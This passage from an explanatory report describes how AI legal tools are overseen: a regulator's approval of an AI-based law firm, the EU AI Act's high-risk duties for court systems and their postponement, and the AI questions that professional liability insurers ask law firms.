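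The approval covers who is responsible, what procedures the firm follows and, to a limited extent, what the system can do. It is not a published accuracy test. It is also weak evidence about other AI-based firms, because a firm that drafted legal arguments would need case law and so could not accept the same restriction. An ordinary solicitors' firm does not need the SRA's approval to start using a new AI tool.

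### Regulating the system under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act goes furthest towards checking the system itself. It classes an AI system as high-risk if its maker intends judicial authorities to use it to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a particular case. Similar systems for resolving disputes outside court can also fall into this category. Software for purely administrative tasks, such as anonymising judgments, falls outside it. So does a research tool for law firms, even if its output reaches a judge.

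Makers of high-risk systems will have to manage known risks, keep technical documentation, record the system's activity and design it so that people can oversee it. They will also have to make it appropriately accurate, and state in the instructions how accurate it is and how they measured that. This would give courts information that buyers of commercial research tools often lack.

The duties are limited as a check on legal accuracy because the Act sets no maximum error rate and because the maker of an AI system for courts carries out the required assessment without an outside tester. A court would therefore still have to test the tool on its own questions.

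The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them for this category to 2 December 2027. Until then, a court that buys such a system has to get the same information through its contract.

### What insurers ask

Insurers have begun to ask law firms about AI when firms apply for or renew professional liability cover. They typically ask which tools the firm uses and for what work, whether it has a written policy, who reviews the output, and whether staff enter confidential client information into AI tools. The answers describe the firm's procedures, but insurers do not normally test the tools or read the firm's briefs, so a firm with a good policy that its lawyers ignore can appear low-risk.

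In England and Wales, solicitors' firms must carry insurance that meets the Solicitors Regulation Authority's minimum terms, which limit what the insurer can exclude. A client who loses money because of a false AI citation should therefore usually have an insurer to claim against. Most American states do not require lawyers to carry insurance, and insurers there have more freedom to exclude claims involving AI. Policies generally don't cover fines, so a lawyer who is fined usually has to pay personally.

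Insurers may learn about mistakes that courts never see, because clients also bring claims over advice letters and contracts. Insurers have published little about how many of those claims involve AI.
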